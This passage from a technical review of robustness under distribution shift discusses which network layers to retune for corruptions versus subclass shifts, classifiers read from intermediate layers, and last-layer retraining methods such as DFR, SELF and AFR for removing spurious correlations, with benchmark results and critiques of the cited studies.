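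Adaptation without labels provides similar evidence. Lee and colleagues updated networks on a stream of corrupted test images, using a method that makes predictions on altered copies of an image more confident and consistent. On CIFAR-10-C, updating the first two layers raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, while updating the last layer left it unchanged. On ImageNet-C, updating the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating every layer reduced it to 1.8%.

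To check that the method can locate a fault, they also deliberately damaged networks by adding random noise to the parameters of one block, then tuned each block in turn. Tuning the damaged block worked best, even better than tuning the whole network. This supports the method, but only for faults confined to one block.

### Hospitals and satellite images

Real shifts are less tidy. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and Lee and colleagues tuned on 100 images from a new one. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, and they tuned on 62 images from Africa, one per class. Both experiments used a vision transformer. The results depend on the optimiser, which was either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or AdamW, an adaptive method that usually suits transformers better:

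| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Embedding (first layer) | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

The SGD columns fit the pattern from the benchmarks. Tuning the embedding layer works best for the new hospital, where the shift resembles a distortion, and tuning the last three blocks works best for the new region, where the shift resembles a change of subclasses. The FMoW figure for the last layer is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs.

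With AdamW, the Camelyon17 result nearly disappears. The original training also used AdamW, and the untuned network now gets 96.2%, better than any of the repaired SGD networks. So the damage depended on how the network was trained as well as on the shift. On FMoW, tuning the last three blocks still works best, and full fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 12.5 points. But with a larger transformer, full fine-tuning gets 52.9%, the last three blocks 52.4% and the last layer 52.3%, which are too close to rank. Finding which layers are damaged in one network is therefore weak evidence about which are damaged in another, even under the same shift.

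### Why the best layer differs

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a network of only two layers,

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v holds those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original network makes no errors.

A corruption replaces every input x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and leaves the correct output y unchanged. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not help. For example, suppose that every entry of Bx is positive for every input, and let A flip the sign of every input. After the flip, every entry is negative, so φ turns them all into zeros. All inputs then have the same features, so the network gives them all the same output whatever v is.

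Now suppose the inputs stay the same and the correct output changes from y to ty. Replacing v with tv corrects the error exactly, but changing B may not. For example, if t is −1 and the entries of v are positive, the correct outputs are negative, and no choice of B can produce them because φ is never negative.

This explains why tuning the right layer can work when tuning the wrong one fails, but not why tuning every layer should be worse than tuning only the right one. To explain the latter, Lee and colleagues drop φ and consider OOD data, half of which resembles the old inputs and half of which lies in new directions. If the fitting set covers the new directions but not all of the old ones, tuning B alone reaches zero error, while full fine-tuning never does.

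The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where the prediction is v(b · x). If an old input x is perpendicular to every fitting example, training never changes b in that direction, so b · x stays correct. But full fine-tuning also changes v, and if v goes from 1 to 1.2, the prediction for x becomes 20% too large. Tuning b alone leaves v unchanged, so the prediction stays correct. The problem disappears with enough examples to cover the old directions too, which fits the shrinking advantage on CIFAR-10-C.

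The theory shows that such shifts exist, but it doesn't show that real shifts are like them. Pixelation, for instance, is not invertible, so no first layer could undo it exactly. The theory also concerns a two-layer network, which has no middle layers, so it doesn't cover the results on unfamiliar subclasses.

### Choosing the block automatically

Tuning each block separately takes one run per block. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the number of runs by using the relative gradient norm, ‖g‖/‖θ‖, where θ is one set of weights and g is the gradient of the loss on the OOD images with respect to θ. A large value means the loss is sensitive to those weights relative to their size. Their method, Auto-RGN, gives such weights a higher learning rate. In a single run, it matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven benchmarks, but it could do much worse than tuning only the best block. On CIFAR-Flip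 it got 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for tuning only the last layer.

Gradients may not identify the best layers to retrain. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and tested all 35 ways of retraining three of them. The three groups selected using gradients on misclassified images ranked 11th, no better than a random choice, although an earlier version of the paper had claimed that the rule worked. Gradients did help to avoid bad choices, since the groups with the smallest gradients were the most harmful to retrain. The experiment concerned ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, not a distribution shift, and used a different rule from Auto-RGN. Still, it shows why researchers should compare a selection rule with all the alternatives, not only with full fine-tuning.

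The results are more encouraging in robotics, where networks have parts with distinct jobs. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fine-tuned one part at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five models, a change in the scene's appearance mostly moved weights in the vision encoder, and a change in the instructions mostly moved weights in the language part. New objects moved weights in both the vision encoder and the part that produces actions.

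Their diagnostic estimates the same ranking from ten unlabelled observations, before any tuning. It combines gradients with a comparison between the new features and stored features from the original conditions. Its median rank correlation with the measured weight movements was 0.91. On a real robot arm given reworded instructions, tuning guided by the diagnostic succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 22, but the guided method trained only 0.04% as many parameters. Syed and colleagues note that weight movement is only a proxy for which parts need to change.

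### Classifying from an earlier layer

If an earlier layer's features have survived the shift, one can leave the network alone and classify from there. Uselis and Oh call the result an intermediate layer classifier. For layer l, with features r_l(x), it is

ILC_l(x) = W_l r_l(x) + b_l

The procedure is short:

1. Freeze the network and pass each fitting image through it, keeping the features at every layer.
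2. Fit a separate W_l and b_l at each layer by minimising cross-entropy.
3. Measure each classifier's accuracy on validation images and keep the best layer, leaving out the final features.
4. To classify a new image, run the network up to that layer and apply its classifier. The later layers are no longer needed.

They leave out the final features in step 3 to compare the best earlier layer with ordinary last-layer retraining. With plenty of OOD labels for fitting, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue. The gain was 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with 100 classes. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points on the same three tests.

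Uselis and Oh chose the layer for these comparisons using the test images themselves, which favours the earlier layers because there are several to choose from. This could account for much of a one-point gain, but is unlikely to account for much of a gain of 6.3 or 16.8 points. Using the sixth of the ResNet's eight feature layers throughout also works well on CIFAR-10-C, averaging 75.7% compared with 70.3% for the final features. The gain isn't only due to having more features, because the sixth layer still led by 4.7 points when they compressed its 4,096 features to 512, the number of final features. On CIFAR-100-C, though, the sixth layer is 1.3 points worse than the final features, so the best layer for one task may be a poor choice for another.

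They also report large gains when OOD labels are scarce, but only the labels used for fitting are scarce. When they fit the classifiers on 3% of the OOD images, they use the other 97% to choose the layer and settings, which someone with few labels in total can't do.

### When only the original data fit the classifier

The more surprising results come from classifiers fitted to the network's own training data. These figures are worst-group accuracies. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one spurious feature, and the right-hand column shows the last layer refitted on balanced held-out images:

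| Benchmark | Last layer, training data | Best earlier layer, training data | Last layer, balanced held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 |

Uselis and Oh still used labelled OOD images to choose the layer, so their results don't apply to someone who has none. On Waterbirds the choice of layer matters little. Always using the layer just before the final features gives 86.7%, which keeps 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained, though Uselis and Oh still used OOD labels to choose the learning rate and penalty. It is less clear how much the choice of layer matters on CelebA. The fifth of the eight layers gets 80.6%, but someone without OOD labels would not know to pick it.

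The right-hand column gives a stronger reason not to use the method as a repair. Its figures come from the same held-out sets that Uselis and Oh used to choose the layer. Anyone who has the labels for those sets would do better to fit a new last layer with them, for reasons the next section explains. The gains also shrink to under one point on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, even when the layer is chosen using the test images.

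The results are more useful as evidence about where the fault lies. Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers are less sensitive to the shift, and measure this with a score for each group g:

sens_l = |1 − dist_l(train_g, test_g) / dist_l(train_g, train_g)|

Here dist_l is the average squared distance between the layer-l features of images from two sets. If this distance is 10 among a group's training images and 15 between its test and training images, the score is |1 − 15/10| = 0.5. A score of 0 means the test images are as close to the training images as the training images are to each other, on average. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups have much higher scores at the final features than at earlier layers.

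This probably reflects memorisation more than sensitivity to a shift. The score compares images from the same group, and only the proportions of the groups change on these benchmarks, so new images of a rare group should resemble the old ones. The main difference is that the network was trained on the old images, so its last layers could have memorised the few rare examples. A head fitted to those same images learns from features that new images don't share. The Waterbirds results support this explanation, because the gap almost disappears when the head is fitted to held-out images, with 93.9% for the final features and 94.0% for the layer before them.

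The data used for fitting in the diagnostic should be new to the network, because refitting the last layer on the original training images can make the final features look worse than they are.

Memorisation does not explain the gains on corrupted images, because the classifiers there were fitted to new images and an earlier layer still worked better. The later layers may have discarded useful information. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) examines one proposed explanation, the tunnel effect. On this view, the first layers of a large network already make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, mostly squeeze each class's features together. This does not hurt performance on the training classes, but it removes distinctions that might be useful for other data. The effect may be stronger in networks trained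 on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. If so, large gains from earlier layers on CIFAR may not carry over to networks with broader training.

### Where to probe a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a vector, which it updates in a series of blocks. Each block first mixes information between patches (attention), then processes each patch separately (the feedforward part). The feedforward part widens the vector (by a factor of four in most vision transformers), applies a non-linear function called the activation, and shrinks the vector back to its original width. Researchers usually train probes on a block's output, but they can also train them on the output of any step inside it.

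*Layer by layer, module by module* compares eight such locations in every block of one transformer with 86 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the best probe on activations reached 63.4% accuracy, and the best on block outputs reached 59.8%. Width alone can't explain the gap, because the vector just before the activation is equally wide and got 59.9%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, block outputs did better, with 92.1% compared to 85.3% for activations. After full fine-tuning on each dataset, the last layers gave the best features again.

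Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the comparison to 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. For each pair of network and dataset, they took the output of the last block as the baseline and computed

gain(l, m) = accuracy at layer l and location m − accuracy at the baseline

They then looked for the largest gain across all layers and locations. Activations were the best location in 64.8% of the 270 pairs, and block outputs in only 5.9%. Finding the best location requires the test labels, so they also tried always reading the activation in the last block. This beat the baseline in 63.7% of the pairs and recovered 42% of the largest possible gain on average. Choosing the best block output for each pair recovered only 32%, even though it used the test labels.

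The earlier study found that activations in the last layers do badly under a strong shift, which seems to contradict this rule. The results may differ because the earlier study used only the summary vector that many transformers carry alongside the patches, while the later study averaged over the patches. A rule about where to probe may therefore hold for only one way of combining the vectors.

In the later study, Odonnat and colleagues also tested distortion directly, by fitting probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and testing them on five corruptions at three severities. As severity increased, the largest possible gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. This agrees with the ResNet results, though the gains are often small in strong networks. In a DINOv3 network with 307 million parameters, the best location was at most 0.5 points ahead of the usual one on three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10,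 but 7.0 points ahead on Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches that look much less like photographs.

A poor diagnostic result from the final block output therefore does not show that a transformer has lost the information. Reading the last activation as well requires one more probe.

### Robustness that appears early in training and fades

If corruptions do most of their damage in the first layers, it would help to know how those layers became vulnerable. Yang, Shi and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared its features for clean and corrupted images in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026). In the first layers, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and grew apart later, especially for severe corruptions. The features in deeper layers did not grow apart in this way.

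They then took the first layers from different points in training, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network. Small changes to the input raised the loss less when the frozen layers came from early in training than when they came from late in training. They also found that common robustness training methods, which mix or distort the training images, narrow the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in deep layers but hardly change it in the first ones.

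This suggested two remedies. Early-phase stabilisation freezes the first layers after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and trains only the rest. Asymmetric weight reversion lets training continue, then resets the first layers to an earlier saved version and gives them a very low learning rate. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stabilisation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and reversion raised it to 43.1%. Yang and colleagues also report 46.5% for reversion with stronger training methods, but they compare it with the 39.2% from plain training, so some of that gain comes from the stronger methods.

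The remedies can lower accuracy on clean images. When combined with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another, stabilisation reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Both remedies also require control over training, or at least a saved early version of the network. Someone with only the finished network can still tune its first block on corrupted images.

One of their own checks casts doubt on the explanation. They tried having stabilisation freeze the first layers at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Every choice beat ordinary training, and robustness fell slightly as the freeze came later. But at epoch 0 the first layers still have their random starting weights, so the benefit may come from stopping these layers from adapting too closely to clean images rather than from preserving something they learned early on. Either explanation puts the weakness in the first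 layers, which fits the results of tuning one block at a time. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to low-level distortions such as noise and blur, and don't expect the remedies to fix shifts in meaning or context.

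## Retraining the last layer to remove a misleading correlation

A network can learn good features and still give wrong answers because its last layer puts too much weight on the background or another cue that was correlated with the label in training. Retraining the last layer on examples without that correlation can correct this. A small calculation shows how the error arises and why different data removes it.

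### An example with two features

Suppose there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and the extractor produces two features, each of which is either +1 or −1. The core feature matches the label in 90% of the training examples and the spurious feature in 95%. Given the label, the two are independent, so an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. The log-odds of class +1 are then a sum with one term per feature:

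ln(P(+1) / P(−1)) = core × ln(0.90/0.10) + spurious × ln(0.95/0.05)

The weight is ln 19, about 2.94, for the spurious feature and ln 9, about 2.20, for the other. The formula is linear, so with enough data, a last layer fitted by minimising cross-entropy learns these weights. When the features disagree, the larger weight determines the prediction, so the classifier always follows the spurious feature and is wrong whenever that feature conflicts with the label.

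When the head is refit on data with groups of equal size, the spurious feature matches the label only half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core feature's weight stays at ln 9.

| Head fitted on | Accuracy where the spurious feature matches the label | Accuracy where it conflicts | Accuracy on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Equal groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |

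Following the spurious feature is the most accurate rule for the training distribution, so the original fit was not a mistake. The new head is five points less accurate on that distribution but is reliable elsewhere. Which head is better depends on where the classifier will be used. The old head's accuracy equals the share of inputs on which the spurious feature matches the label, so it is more accurate than the new head as long as that share is above 90%.

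The groups don't have to be exactly equal either. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction p of the fitting examples, its weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.8 the weight is ln 4, about 1.39, so the core feature already decides every case and the accuracies are the same as with equal groups. Real features take many values, so the improvement is more gradual, but much of it can come well before the groups are equal.

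### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train the whole network on the training data in the ordinary way. This needs no group labels.
2. Pass a held-out set with known groups through the frozen extractor, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
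4. Discard the old head and fit a new one to this balanced subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

Step 4 minimises

Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ Σ_{c,j} |W_{c,j}|

where p_{y_i}(x_i) is the probability of the correct class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the head drops features that it doesn't need. To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fit heads on half of the held-out set and compare their worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the whole set with the best value.

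They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
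|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show how much retraining reduces accuracy if conditions stay the same. On three of the benchmarks, mean accuracy falls by four to five points, much as in the two-feature example.

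Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Its worst-group accuracies on the four benchmarks are 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Retraining only the last layer does about as well on all but MultiNLI and needs group labels only for the held-out set.

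The details of the fit matter because the balanced subsets are small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532 images for 2,048 features. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits instead of using one raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 85% to 88.6%.

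There is less agreement about how to balance the groups. One can discard examples from the larger groups, as in step 3, or keep everything and draw the rare groups more often. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% by discarding and 67.7% by drawing more often, and concluded that the choice is very important. LaBonte and colleagues found little difference, with 88.1% and 87.0%. They used the same penalty on large weights in both versions, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared their full method with a short training run adapted from Kang and colleagues' code. The penalty may therefore matter more than the way of balancing, since an unpenalised head can memorise a few rare examples that are drawn repeatedly. Hill and colleagues, who used no penalty, also found that discarding worked better on CelebA, which fits this explanation.

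### Evidence that the features were already there

The success of a new head suggests that the network had learned to recognise birds all along. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this more directly by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation, then testing them on the same birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
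|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

When the background is removed at test time, all three networks reach about 94% accuracy without retraining. Even the network that never saw a waterbird on land can tell the birds apart when there is no background to mislead it.

They also found that a network's score for a photograph is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The head therefore combines bird and background much as the log-odds formula combines its two terms, which helps explain why changing the weights is enough.

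The original classifier's performance is a poor guide to the quality of its features. One network trained with a stronger penalty on large weights had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1% on Waterbirds, but retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

Much of this depends on pretraining, however. All of these networks started from ImageNet weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, worst-group accuracy still reached 85.0%. The extractor must have learned the core features before the last layer is retrained, and a small dataset with a strong correlation may not be enough for that.

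### When the correlation is perfect

If a cue predicts the label perfectly in the training data, the network may learn only that cue. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST in the top half and a car or a truck from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. The label depends on the vehicle, which is much harder to recognise than the digit.

When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the head on balanced images raised it only to about the level reached with an extractor trained on the digits alone, which gets 61.4% where guessing gets 50%, so there is no sign that the network had learned anything useful about vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new head recovered nearly all of the achievable accuracy. The other 1% can only be classified by the vehicle, and those images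 were enough for the extractor to learn vehicle features.

A perfect correlation lowers accuracy less when the core feature is easy to learn. When the bottom half of the image showed a handwritten 7 or 9 instead of a vehicle, retraining the last layer gave about 99% accuracy, compared with 92% for features trained on the top digits alone. On a five-class version of coloured MNIST, where each pair of digits had its own colour, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3% under a perfect correlation. Under a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without any correlation.

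### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Each benchmark so far has one known spurious feature and two or three classes. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained on all of ImageNet, and the results were more modest.

For backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. They fitted one head on ordinary images and another on images whose objects had been cut out and pasted onto random backgrounds. When they changed the background, the prediction stayed the same for 87.5% of images with the first head and 92.4% with the second. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, so about three quarters of these errors remained.

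ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in only 21.4% of its decisions. The researchers refitted its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, which removes most of the original texture. This raised the figure to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 10.9 points.

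Refitting the last layer on ordinary and stylised images together was a better compromise. It raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2% on ImageNet-R and from 39.8% to 40.7% on ImageNet-C, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Training the whole network on the same mixture gave 27.6% on ImageNet-R and 45.7% on ImageNet-C. Refitting therefore gained nearly as much as full training on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, but less than a sixth as much on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. This agrees with the evidence that corruptions mostly damage the first layers, which a new last layer can't repair. On a vision transformer, by contrast, refitting gained 2.3 points on ImageNet-C and none on ImageNet-R, so results from one network may not hold for another.

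### Balancing classes when the groups are unknown

Deep feature reweighting needs someone to know what the spurious feature is and to label it in the held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues asked how much of the gain survives without those labels. Their simplest method refits the head on held-out data while drawing each class equally often, whatever the groups. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
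|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New head, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New head, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| New head, SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| New head, balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

(The CivilComments figures use a version that merges all the mentioned identities into one spurious feature, so they aren't comparable with the 70.1% from deep feature reweighting.)

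Group sizes explain most of the differences between benchmarks. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. Balancing the classes raises their share to 2.9%, which helps but is still far below the 25% they would have in a group-balanced set. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

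LaBonte and colleagues also varied the amount of data from the worst groups while keeping the total size of the fitting set constant. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the gain over ordinary training. The two-feature example suggests this pattern, because the spurious weight can fall below the core weight long before the groups are equal in size.

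### Selecting examples on which two networks disagree

To get closer to balanced groups, LaBonte and colleagues developed selective last-layer finetuning, or SELF. It looks for examples that are likely to come from rare groups, without knowing what the groups are:

1. Save a copy of the network from early in training, and finish training the original.
2. Run both on the held-out examples, and compare their class probabilities.
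3. Pick the n examples on which the probabilities differ most, and ask someone to label their classes.
4. Continue training the existing head on those examples, drawing each class equally often.

The difference in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/q_c), where p and q are the two networks' probabilities. It is zero when p and q are identical.

Rare examples tend to produce disagreement because the two networks weight the features differently. Suppose the early network gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 3, and the finished network gives them weights of 3 and 2. On an example where both features point to class +1, the scores are 4 and 5, so both networks confidently predict +1. If the core feature points to +1 and the spurious feature points to −1, the scores are −2 and 1, so the networks disagree. Either network can be the one that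 relies more on the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified linear model.

On CivilComments, selecting examples by disagreement gives a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 62.7% to 65.8% for selecting the examples that a network gets wrong. Worst-group accuracy falls during ordinary training on this dataset, so the early network's mistakes are a poor way to find the rare groups. On MultiNLI, selecting by mistakes works slightly better, with 72.2% to 73.3% against 70.7% for disagreement.

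It is unclear how much of SELF's success comes from how it selects examples. LaBonte and colleagues got 80.2% on CelebA when they used the same procedure with n randomly chosen examples, well above the 73.7% from refitting on the whole held-out set with balanced classes. Continuing to train the old head on a small set may therefore account for more than half of SELF's gain on CelebA, though the random version's results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 6.4 points). On MultiNLI, random selection gave only 65.0%, so the choice of examples does seem to matter there.

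SELF needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples, and sometimes for as few as 20. LaBonte and colleagues also use a small validation set with group labels to choose n and other settings. They report that the method still works well with 1% of those labels, or 6 examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

### Weighting examples by the network's errors

Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, keeps all the held-out examples and changes how much each one counts. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training data and refit the head on the other 20%. A held-out example i gets the weight

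μ_i = β_{y_i} exp(−γ p̂_i) / Σ_j β_{y_j} exp(−γ p̂_j)

Here p̂_i is the probability that the original network gave to the example's true class, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples of class y, and γ controls how strongly errors count. The new head then minimises

Σ_i μ_i × (cross-entropy on example i) + λ ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where φ contains the new head's parameters and φ̂ the old ones. The last term keeps the new head from moving so far towards the difficult examples that it fails on the easy ones.

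If γ = 4 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.10 for one example and 0.95 for another of the same class, the first example gets about 30 times the weight of the second, since exp(4 × (0.95 − 0.10)) = exp(3.4) ≈ 30. The first could be a waterbird on land that the network confidently calls a landbird, and the second a waterbird on water that it classifies correctly. With γ = 0, errors don't affect the weights, and the method only balances the classes.

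On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 brings each group's share of the total weight to between 15% and 31%, although two of the groups make up 95% of the examples. That balance depends on very few images. A fifth of the training data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and together they receive at least 15% of the weight. Qiu and colleagues measure how concentrated the weight is with the effective sample size, 1/Σ_i μ_i². It is 1,000 if 1,000 examples count equally, and 50 if only 50 of them share all the weight equally. On Waterbirds, the effective sample size drops sharply as γ rises to about 6, then levels off, and worst-group accuracy slowly declines from there.

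AFR gets worst-group accuracies of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI. The CelebA result is lower than with balanced groups because blond women are also harder than average for the original network and far outnumber blond men, so weighting examples by the network's errors gives the women most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a second network to find the best possible weights from the original predictions and the class labels, but even those weights could not balance the groups on CelebA. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached 86%. A better weighting formula is therefore unlikely to close the gap without extra information, such as group labels or a second network's predictions.

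The method also can't make up for weak core features. On chest X-rays from two collections, where the source of the image is correlated with pneumonia, ordinary training got 95.3% accuracy on average and 4.4% on the worst group. AFR raised the worst group to 56.0% but lowered the average to 70.1%. Deep feature reweighting with true group labels had a similar result, with 59.8% on the worst group and 64.2% on average. The original classifier mostly recognised the source, and without that cue, accuracy on the worst group is not much better than guessing.

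Group labels still help in choosing γ and λ. Qiu and colleagues found that about five labelled examples were enough for this on Waterbirds. Fitting a head directly to so few examples did worse than ordinary training. When many group labels are available, fitting the head directly to the labelled examples can work better than using them only to choose γ and λ, as it does on CelebA.

### Why retraining helps

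The most puzzling result was what LaBonte and colleagues called a "free lunch". They split the training data as described earlier, keeping 5% for the new last layer, and the resulting model beat class-balanced training on all the data on three of the four benchmarks, by up to 17 points. Yet the groups were just as unequal in that 5% as in the rest of the data.

Hill and colleagues first tried to explain this with a two-part hypothesis. The first part was neural collapse, in which a network's features for each class can shrink towards the class average during long training. That average depends mostly on the largest group, so a head fitted to collapsed features would be biased towards that group. The second part was that held-out features would not have collapsed, so gradient descent on them would move the new head towards the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as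 far as possible from the boundary between classes. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

To test for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages:

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_within Σ_between†)

where K is the number of classes, the two Σ's are covariance matrices, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would make NC₁ zero. Computing it exactly for the ResNet-50 would take about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated it from random vectors, which takes about 2 MiB.

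NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on the training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other. However, the measurements used 100,352 numbers per image, 49 times as many as the head of a ResNet-50 uses. The features were apparently taken before the network averages them over positions in the image, so the test could have missed some collapse in the averaged features.

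The margin explanation did no better. Across runs, the smallest margin in a group was only weakly related to accuracy on that group, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.53. These correlations are rough because they come from three runs per benchmark. The stronger evidence against the explanation is that the head was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, so that solution can't explain the head's accuracy.

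Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that a new head helps when the data used to train it have better group balance than the original training data. They varied the size ratio of the smaller groups to the larger ones from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ordinary networks on the held-out data as well.

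Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin transformer in place of the ResNet. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training also correlated with worst-group accuracy after retraining, with average correlations of 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.75 on CelebA, near 1 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations show only that the two accuracies rise and fall together, so the pattern of gains and losses is better evidence for the explanation.

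The result was the same with the benchmarks' natural proportions. Without class balancing, a new head fitted to equally unbalanced data was worse than ordinary training or within one standard deviation of it on all four benchmarks. However, balancing the classes only when fitting the new head could match the best class-balanced version of ordinary training, even if the original network was poor. Three combinations of methods did better than every version of ordinary training by at least one standard deviation. With 16 combinations on each benchmark, a few such results could arise by chance, though Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may also matter.

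On this account, the methods without group labels work because they balance the groups indirectly. AFR gives more weight to the network's errors, which are more common in rare groups, and SELF selects examples from those groups. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the "free lunch" to a weak baseline, because sampling the rare class more often harms ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids that harm because it leaves the features unchanged.

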